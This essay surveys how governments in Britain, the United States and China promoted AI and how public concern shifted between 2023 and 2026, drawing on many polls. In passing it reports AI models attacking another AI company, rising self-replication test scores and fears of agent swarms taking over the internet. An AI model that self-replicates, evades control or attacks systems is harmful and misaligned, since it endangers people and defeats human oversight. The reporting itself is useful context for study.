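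The institute gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI, and closer links with defence and intelligence bodies. The government announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, Kyle signed a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reports that he wanted more such agreements. A UK government press release (2025) called the change a "reset", though Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change.

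In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI, and warned that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own. The change of word also matters because engineers use "safety" for accidents as well as attacks, whereas "security" suggests an enemy. Each of the examples in Kyle's letter involves a person misusing AI, so a reader could easily forget that an AI system might cause a catastrophe without any attacker. Some inferred from the timing that the British government wanted to please the new US administration, which disliked the word "safety" and renamed its own institute that June.

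Yet the government kept loss of control in the institute's work. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. That December it reported that models' success rate on simplified tests of the skills needed to copy themselves had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. The critics are right that the institute no longer focuses on bias and that its new name hides part of its work from the public, but the evidence that the institute itself gave catastrophic risk a lower priority is much weaker.

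### British opinion before and after the turn

Since 2016 the polling company YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI was 5 percent in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent in early June 2023. No other cause gained support between the last two surveys. The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from AI rose from 44 to 64 percent. But nuclear war still led with 55 percent, and people were no more likely than before to expect human extinction in their lifetime.

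The Bletchley summit cannot have caused this rise, which came five months earlier. Sunak was responding to public concern at least as much as he was leading it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and its more capable model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. An open letter on 22 March called for a pause in AI research, and the extinction statement came out days before the June survey.

Fewer people named AI when they had no list of causes to choose from. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked respondents to name, in their own words, the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9 percent mentioned AI, about as many as mentioned natural disasters. In December 2025, after the shift in government policy, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, and 75 percent were, including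 29 percent who were very concerned. The first survey measured whether AI came to mind, while the second measured whether people shared a concern put to them, so the results do not show that fear of extinction rose sharply between the two.

Two well-known surveys ended too early to measure the effect of the turn. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, questioned more than 4,000 adults in November 2022 and 3,513 in a second survey published in March 2025. The share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 to 72 percent, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). But the second round of interviews took place in November 2024, two months before the Action Plan, according to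 NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* The fourth wave of the government's tracker, DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), came out that December with a foreword in which a minister praised AI's "unparalleled potential". Both surveys are useful as evidence of opinion before the turn, as is ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), which describes a poll in which worry, anxiety and fear had all grown since 2023, while ministers were still talking about safety.

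The best survey series spanning the turn comes from the ONS (2026), Britain's official statistics office, which recruits respondents from people who took part in earlier official surveys. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) also compares how people weigh AI's risks and benefits over time, and Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) tracks views of products and services that use AI.

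| Repeated question | Before the Action Plan | After it |
|---|---|---|
| ONS: AI has more risks than benefits | 26% (November 2023), 25% (August 2024) | 38% (June 2026) |
| ONS: disagree that AI will benefit me | 14% (November 2023) | 20% (August 2025), 27% (June 2026) |
| King's College London: more risks than benefits | 48% (October 2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Ipsos: AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 46% (2023) | 38% (2026) |

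Answers to all four questions moved against AI. The size of the change is less certain, since King's found a rise of only 4 points while the ONS found 12. The ONS also changed the definition of AI it gave respondents, adding self-driving vehicles to the examples and a remark that AI can work independently. These additions might have alarmed some respondents. But the definition has stayed the same since August 2025, and the share who disagreed that AI would benefit them still rose by 7 points in the following ten months.

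Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of people telling the ONS that AI brought more risks than benefits rose by 13 points, while the share who said they did not know fell from 10 to 5 percent. People who previously had no view could account for at most 5 points of the rise. At least 8 points must reflect people who would earlier have called the risks and benefits equal, or seen more benefits.

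### Why concern kept rising

The government's shift may have had no effect on most people. Few voters follow the names of government institutes, and many had stronger reasons to think about AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful, cheap model a week after the Action Plan, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A year later, nearly six in ten Britons agreed with him, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry rose further in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI.

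Fear for jobs would explain the timing well. The share of adults who told the ONS that employment was an important issue facing the country rose from 31 percent in June 2024 to 54 percent in June 2026. But the ONS found no difference between age groups in the share who saw more risks than benefits from AI, even though only 4 percent of people aged 70 and over thought AI could put their own job at risk, compared with nearly half of those under 50. Older people may worry about their grandchildren's jobs, or about something else. When the ONS asked how AI could harm them, 81 percent of adults chose the difficulty of telling whether information is fake, and 77 percent chose the use of their data without consent.

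Most of the rise in concern is therefore not clearly about catastrophe, and concern might have risen faster if ministers had kept repeating the Bletchley warning. But the surveys are evidence against the simple prediction that official optimism calms the public. Concern was flat in the ONS series in the nine months after the government warned of catastrophic harm, and it grew after the government began to emphasise opportunity.

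### Does safety help adoption?

Ministers deny that they had to choose between promotion and caution. In a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle described the prosperity promised in the Action Plan and said that none of it was possible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents". On this argument, testing AI systems helps the industry grow because people and companies will not rely on systems they think are dangerous. Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) make a similar case in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, written for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that strongly favours the technology. The institute's survey of more than 3,700 adults, reported in Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*, found that 38 percent saw AI mainly as an economic risk and 20 percent as an opportunity, and that lack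 of trust was the greatest barrier to adoption.

People's use of AI only partly supports this. In an official survey of 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026, DSIT (2026) found that 59 percent had used generative AI in the previous three months, although 74 percent were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. Many Britons evidently use a technology they distrust. King's found, however, that 42 percent deliberately limit their use, largely because of privacy and security. Only 4 percent told the ONS that they would trust AI with decision-making in government, which is awkward for a plan that relies heavily on public services.

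If a lack of trust does limit adoption, the government's argument supports more regulation than ministers have introduced. Seven in ten people said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI. Parker, who works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that companies should have to show that a model is safe before they sell it. By December 2025, when Parker wrote this, the government had moved towards a lighter approach than the binding rules promised in Labour's manifesto.

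## AI in the United States, 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump denied that AI could cause a catastrophe, which British ministers had not done even as they talked less about the risk after 2024. In September 2026 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and two weeks later he ordered federal agencies to rename the technology "Super Intelligence". By then his administration had been promoting AI for twenty months, but most Americans were still worried about it. Republicans and Democrats had been about equally concerned in 2025, but their levels of concern had since diverged.

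### A race to win

Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight. On 23 July, the administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan's goal was "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). On the same day, Trump signed orders to help American companies export chips and models to allies, and to speed up federal permits for data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

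Officials also acknowledged in the plan that the inner workings of the most advanced models were poorly understood. They recommended research on controlling such models and government tests for national security risks, including biological weapons. The administration had therefore put reasons for caution in writing fourteen months before the president called the danger from AI a hoax.

The public campaign included little of this caution. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories to use AI in scientific research. A White House task force promotes AI lessons for schoolchildren and training for their teachers. First Lady Melania Trump sponsors a national AI competition for schools, and companies have signed a pledge to pay for AI education. The planners of Atoms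 for Peace considered schools just as important.

The government advertises all these programmes on one website, SI.gov. Its home page, the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, reads, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." Apart from a passing reference to "frontier security", the page does not mention any danger from the technology.

The administration's main reason for promoting AI is the race with China. Trump has said that the race will have a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists other reasons AI appeals to him, including a building boom, a rising stock market and technology executives who compete for his attention.

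### The posts of 14 September 2026

In July 2026, AI models from OpenAI carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited the attack in an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that weekend that slowing down would be worthwhile despite the drawbacks.

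Trump replied on the Monday with a series of posts, reported in the Associated Press article *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026). He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles. Over speakerphone, Trump told an audience of thousands that "the robots will not be taking over".

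Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. He was questioning the executives' business sense, but if the rules really would bankrupt them, their warning deserves more weight because it went against their own interest. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, instead blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated operation connected to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run.

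A commercial motive is possible, because safety rules might burden small competitors more than they burden OpenAI or Anthropic. But rules that protected the large companies would not bankrupt them, so Trump's and Sacks's explanations are hard to combine. Neither explanation is relevant to whether a swarm of AI agents could do what Amodei feared.

The government had also treated some AI as dangerous. It had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump boasted in the same series of posts that his administration had stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. A president could believe that AI companies need watching and still think an AI takeover is a fantasy, but the first belief contradicts the claim that every bad thing about AI is a hoax.

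The argument about China is stronger, but it concerns the consequences of slowing down, not the size of the danger. If American companies paused alone, Chinese companies might catch up and build equally dangerous systems, so even someone who thought catastrophe quite likely could oppose a pause. The argument is much weaker if the two countries could agree to slow down together, and Altman had asked the government to help with that kind of international coordination. Trump described the risk as a hoax, which let him avoid saying how much risk he would accept to stay ahead.

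### Renaming the technology

When Trump launched the Action Plan in July 2025, he objected to the word "artificial" and called AI "pure genius" instead. On 19 September 2026 he asked his followers on social media to choose a new name for AI from Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence. Three days later he told the United Nations that the name would be Super Intelligence, or SI.

Trump made "Super Intelligence" the official name for AI in an executive order on 29 September. The order instructed the executive branch to use the new term wherever the law allowed and to stop acknowledging the old one. His stated reason was that the new name better captured the technology's promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities". *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia were at the White House that day and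 signed a separate accord that also used the new name.

In Lawler's account, which differs from the official one, leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley wanted a name without AI's bad associations because they feared that public hostility to AI and data centres would hold back the technology. Trump came close to confirming this when he said that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. Two weeks earlier, he had called its dangers a hoax.

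Before President Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", the term usually meant a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Many arguments about losing control of AI are about such a system. The order applied the term to everything US law already defined as artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, such as a film recommendation service. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

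This could make it harder to discuss catastrophic risk seriously. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, clearly meaning something more advanced than software that recommends films. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would reserve the term for the most advanced language models, those that had reached superintelligence or were close to it.

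Compliance with the rebrand has been broad but inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both the old and new terms on the websites of several departments. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". On 13 November, during a nationwide halt to flights, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be the cause. Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," and added that he could not rule anything out.

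In a YouGov poll conducted in the week of the order and reported by Lawler, 53 percent thought "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9 percent chose "super intelligence". This result does not show whether the new name changes how dangerous the technology seems. People may dislike the name and still find it reassuring, or they may find "super" more frightening than "artificial". Trump raised the second possibility on 4 December, when he praised the new term but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

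### Guardrails and Republican dissent

That remark was part of a gradual change in tone. In June 2026, more than 16 months after revoking his predecessor's AI oversight order, Trump had issued his own. In October he set up a task force on Super Intelligence under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force has since issued guidance to companies on complying with the law. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He no longer dismissed the danger entirely, but he still judged safety rules mainly by their effect on the AI race.

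Other Republicans had disagreed with him well before that. In July 2025 the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced models for federal testing, including tests for loss of control. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed new state AI laws in December 2025, the same month Trump ordered the Justice Department to fight such laws.

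Texas governor Greg Abbott broke with the president over data centres, saying that the companies building them had dug their own grave (Stan, 2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*). Abbott was not warning about human extinction, and neither was the Senate when it defended the states' right to make their own laws. Hawley's bill was more directly about catastrophic risk. Republican voters looking to their leaders for guidance could therefore find prominent politicians on both sides, which should have weakened any effect of Trump's elite cue.

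### How the parties moved apart

Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI when the technology first became widely known. In a YouGov poll of registered voters reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Little seemed to have changed by 2025, with Trump back in office. Pew Research Center found almost no difference between the parties in June, and a Clearer Thinking study with data from October found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

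The pollsters YouGov and AP-NORC both surveyed Americans about AI in the second half of September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wide partisan gap, with 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. AP-NORC asked about the pace of development, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the results. The table compares these two surveys with earlier ones.

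| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| YouGov, July 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, published July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
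| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Labow, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

Part of the pattern comes from differences in the survey questions. The Wisconsin figures include everyone who saw at least some risk, and they were almost identical for the two parties. YouGov's September figures include only people who considered the risks very serious. Republicans may have been as likely as Democrats to see AI as risky but less likely to consider the risks very serious, which would produce a gap only in YouGov's figures.

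The two questions about pace are easier to compare. The share of Democrats who thought AI was moving too fast was 8 points higher in late September than in July, while the share of Republicans was 2 points lower. Trump's posts came between the two surveys. But different pollsters ran the surveys, using different wording and recruitment methods, and those differences could easily account for a few points of change.

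A longer YouGov series avoids that problem. It asks people how concerned they are that AI will wipe out humanity. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46 percent in April 2023 and 43 percent in November 2023 (YouGov 2023), then 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June 2025 (YouGov 2025). The June survey had a margin of error of about 4 points, so these figures show no clear trend during the first months of Trump's second term.

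Concern that AI could end humanity has risen among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 percent and 44 percent.

One explanation is that AI became more alarming in general, but Trump's optimism kept conservative concern from rising with liberal concern, leaving it some 20 points lower than it would otherwise have been. It is equally possible that conservatives would not have become more worried under any president, and that liberals turned against AI because Trump and his allies in the industry were promoting it. In that case, the promotion created distrust among his opponents but did not reassure his supporters. The survey figures fit both explanations, because nobody can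 observe what conservatives would have thought without the promotion.

There is some evidence against a strong calming effect. Gallup (2026) found in May that Republicans were still the most trusting political group on AI, but that the share expressing trust had fallen from 41 to 35 percent in a year, the largest fall in any group. If the administration's praise of AI were enough to calm its supporters, their trust should have risen. It might have fallen further without the campaign, but the simplest reading is that Republicans had reasons for distrust that the president's praise did not remove.

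The timing also suggests that the hoax posts did not start the split. In the survey of February and March 2026, Democrats were already 9 points more likely than Republicans to fear that a technology would end the human race, although that question did not name AI. In February, YouGov (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than others to trust AI. Republicans and Democrats also rated AI companies very differently in the 2026 Axios Harris poll, which measures companies' reputations. The posts may have widened a gap that was already opening, but the September surveys cannot show by how much because they are too close together and too unlike the earlier ones.

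### Worry after the posts

The posts may have changed the partisan gap, but they did not persuade most Americans that the danger was imaginary. Besides the 73 percent concerned about human survival, Quinnipiac's September poll found that 91 percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Independent safety standards for AI companies had the support of 86 percent, even if these slowed development, and 9 percent opposed them. Asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

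Other polls that month had broadly similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and wanted development to slow but not stop. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) cites a Politico poll in which a majority saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity. "Terrified" overstates that finding, because a person can accept that a disaster is possible without being frightened of it.

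The AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 8 percent too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. About eight in ten, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. The parties disagreed more about how much to prioritize competition with other countries, which was the president's main argument. Thirty-one percent approved of how Trump was handling AI.

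These majorities existed before September. In the July YouGov survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, as did 59 percent in a Fox News survey in January, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac provides the best comparison because it asked an identical question in March and September. In March, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53 percent in September. The share expecting more good than harm was 34 percent both times.

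This stability is weak evidence that the campaign had no effect. Amodei and Altman published their warnings at most two days before Trump's posts, so every poll taken after the posts also came after the warnings, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The July cyberattack had already put rogue AI agents in the news, and both parties were campaigning for the midterm elections. None of the surveys compared people who had seen the posts with similar people who had not.

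In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot. Americans may still have taken the leaders' warnings seriously because the leaders seemed to be speaking against their own interest. Or they may have relied on other evidence, such as the cyberattack, and paid little attention to either the executives or the president.

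When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Trump had aimed his sharpest ridicule at the idea of robots taking over. Even if he had convinced people that this would not happen, he would not have addressed the more common fear, since he said little about terrorists or hostile states using AI.

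Most voters also gave AI low priority as an issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent placed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two. These voters may still care about the risk but think that extinction is far off or that politicians can do nothing about it.

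That combination of high agreement and low salience existed before Trump called the risk a hoax, so his posts cannot have caused it. It may have made the posts politically easier, because a president risks few votes by dismissing a danger that does not decide how most people vote. Data centres mattered more to voters.

### The data centre votes

On 19 September Trump added the campaign against AI to his list of Democratic hoaxes, alongside the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that opposition to data centres had largely failed once communities saw the salaries and tax revenue. That week a New York Times and Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters had found 61 percent against building data centres to power AI, as Stan reports. Opposition was higher among Democrats, at 75 percent, but 47 percent of Republicans were also opposed, so it was not a Democratic invention.

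Six weeks later, on 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The votes were part of a sustained backlash. Opposition to local data centres had already risen in the Annenberg surveys earlier in the year, New York had paused permits for large projects, and many of the new restrictions will outlast the campaign that produced them. However, the votes do not measure national opinion, because such measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents have already organised. They also targeted data centres more than AI itself, and a person who uses an AI model every day can still vote against a data centre nearby.

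The opponents' stated reasons were mostly local. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution. Electricity prices had been a prominent issue for months. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improved, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job losses. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports a 2025 poll in which 72 percent were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, but the gap was smaller for AI than for the other industries in the poll.

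Trump offered local employment as a reason to accept data centres, but Americans increasingly associate AI with job losses. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. The increase was especially large among adults under 30, from 62 to 75 percent. A few permanent jobs may not persuade a town to accept a data centre if its residents expect the computers inside to replace many more workers elsewhere.

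Opponents of data centres do not usually cite catastrophic risk as a reason. The votes are therefore not evidence that Americans had rejected Trump's claim about extinction, though other polls suggest that most had. Some voters probably worried about both catastrophe and local effects. Someone who fears losing control of AI cannot vote on that issue locally, and might vote against a data centre while talking about water. Separating the motives would require a survey that asked the same voters about both.

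State promotion probably contributed to the backlash more directly by helping to bring an abstract technology to particular towns than by its slogans. The administration had hurried federal permits for data centres since July 2025. Japan's government had responded to similar local resistance to nuclear reactors in the 1970s by paying the host towns. Trump instead told Americans that the opposition was a hoax, which gave households worried about their electricity bills no reason to change their minds. Invoking the race with China did little to persuade them either, because its promised benefits were national, while the noise, power lines and demand for water were local.

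## AI in China

The Chinese government has promoted AI for longer than Trump's administration has, and with far more control over the press. It has also published warnings that AI could escape human control, the danger Trump called a hoax. In surveys, Chinese people are among the most optimistic in the world about AI. State promotion may explain some of this optimism, but people in several countries with much freer media are nearly as enthusiastic.

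### From the 2017 plan to "AI Plus"

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan called for a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan a year by then, and for schools to teach AI. Officials were to report AI's achievements in old and new media so that the whole society would come to support its healthy development. They were also to "guide" public opinion on the social, ethical and legal problems AI might cause. The American planners of Atoms for Peace had similar aims for publicity in 1954, but they kept them in a working draft.

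*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders favour growth or control depending on how they judge the country's technology and economy. Between 2021 and 2023, regulators wrote rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. By August 2025 the emphasis was on growth again, and the State Council set out its "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its targets were for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. From September 2025, Beijing's schools had to give pupils at least eight hours of AI lessons a year.

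State media and much of the Chinese internet have mostly presented AI as an economic opportunity. Communication researchers compared 140,000 articles about AI published from 2015 to 2018 on People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, and on public accounts on WeChat, the country's main messaging app. They used software to group articles by words that tend to occur together, and compared the number of positive and negative words. Companies and government bodies dominated on both platforms, the tone was strongly positive and there was little criticism, although the researchers had expected WeChat writers to challenge the official narrative. On People's Daily Online, social and ethical questions were too rare to form a theme of their own.

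The similarity could come from censorship, companies' publicity or real agreement, and word counts cannot show which. Public accounts also resemble news sites and blogs more than private conversation. *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025) analysed 20,037 posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025 on Weibo, a site more like Twitter. Institutions mostly wrote about complying with the rules, while ordinary users expressed a range of emotions and often used satire.

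Journalists have been critical too. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* counts dozens of Chinese investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work. Official events are more one-sided. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* reports that at a state-backed internet media forum in Zhengzhou in 2026, speakers on AI in journalism talked almost entirely about its advantages for producing content.

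### How optimistic people are

In a survey published by the research company Ipsos in January 2022, 78 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of any country surveyed, compared with 35 percent of Americans. The magazine Asterisk puts the latest figures at more than 85 percent in China and less than 45 percent in the United States. These figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which notes that Ipsos supplied the 2025 data for China separately and may not have published them itself.

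In October 2025, the public relations firm Edelman surveyed 1,000 people online in mainland China and about as many in each of four other countries. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports that 87 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 67 percent of Brazilians and 32 percent of Americans. In China, 54 percent embraced the growing use of AI and 10 percent rejected it, compared with 17 percent and 49 percent in the United States.

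Chinese respondents express more concern about AI when a survey asks about problems. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) summary of the Chinese results, only 10 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but 67 percent were concerned about negative outcomes and 51 percent had experienced or seen some. Ipsos (2026) found that 79 percent of Chinese respondents used AI tools without always trusting them, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets it compared.

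The most detailed evidence on Chinese views of catastrophic AI risk comes from *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024), an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the most prestigious in China. Corvino and Li recruited the students through online forums open only to current students and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society.

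The students ranked AI last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them almost the same question a year earlier. Students were also asked how worried they were that AI might one day endanger humanity. Corvino and Li report that 17 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed, so it is unclear whether students were rating their worry or the likelihood of the threat.

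Other answers were more cautious. When students ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. They may have considered the end of humanity unlikely but among the worst things AI could cause. Thirty-five percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43 percent opposed it. In American polls a year earlier, 51 to 61 percent supported a pause.

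The most lopsided result was on regulation. Eighty-five percent of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 6 percent did not. Students at two elite universities cannot represent the whole country, but a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research group in Beijing, also found broad support for regulation. In that survey, 91 percent wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for large models used in social services, while 27 percent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Optimism about AI in China evidently coexists with support for regulating it.

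### Official messages, growth and the "last bus"

If media control were the main cause of Chinese optimism about AI, people elsewhere in Asia should be much less enthusiastic. The table compares the share of people excited about AI with the general trust index from Edelman (2026), which averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations.

| Country | Ipsos: excited about AI | Edelman: general trust |
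|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 80 |
| India | 79% | 74 |
| Thailand | 77% | 65 |
| Indonesia | 76% | 73 |
| South Korea | 74% | 46 |
| Malaysia | 71% | 71 |

South Korea is the most useful comparison. It has competitive elections and a combative press, and its people trust their institutions slightly less than Americans do, yet 74 percent are excited about AI. Neither state-controlled media nor high trust in institutions is therefore necessary for that level of enthusiasm. But the governments of the comparison countries also promote AI, so the comparison tests the effect of state control of the media, not of promotion as a whole. Official messages could explain some of China's lead of 4 to 12 points, but many other differences between the countries could account for it instead.

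Chinese people also ignore official messages about technology, as their wariness of state-backed genetically modified crops shows. In January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a 1999 pop song about Windows 98 and a bright future, as "New Bot", about AI and robots, but the remake was not a hit. Official warnings can fail as well. When an AI agent called OpenClaw became popular in 2026, the authorities repeatedly warned that it was a security risk, but people still queued outside technology companies' offices to have engineers install it.

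Economic experience explains some of the pattern. In the 47-country survey, 57 percent of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. China built its first long high-speed railways in the 2000s and had 50,000 kilometres of them by 2025, and many people went straight from cash to paying by phone. Older people saw the largest improvement, and Edelman found that 86 percent of Chinese people aged 55 and over trusted AI, compared with 88 percent of those under 35. In Britain the figures were 18 and 59 percent.

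The age pattern could also reflect a strong effect of state television on older viewers. Brazil does not fit the growth explanation well. Its economy has grown slowly for most of the past decade, yet trust in AI there rose by 14 points between November 2023 and October 2025, compared with 9 in China. National pride may also matter. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* describes how foreign praise for Seedance 2.0, a Chinese video generator, became a top trend on Chinese social media.

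In Asterisk, Zilan Qian argues that much apparent enthusiasm is fear. In the late 1990s the government closed or restructured unprofitable state companies, and more than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. Meanwhile, people in the southern factory cities grew richer. Many Chinese concluded that change was unstoppable and that anyone who failed to adapt had only themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality, in which every new opportunity seems like the last. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses.

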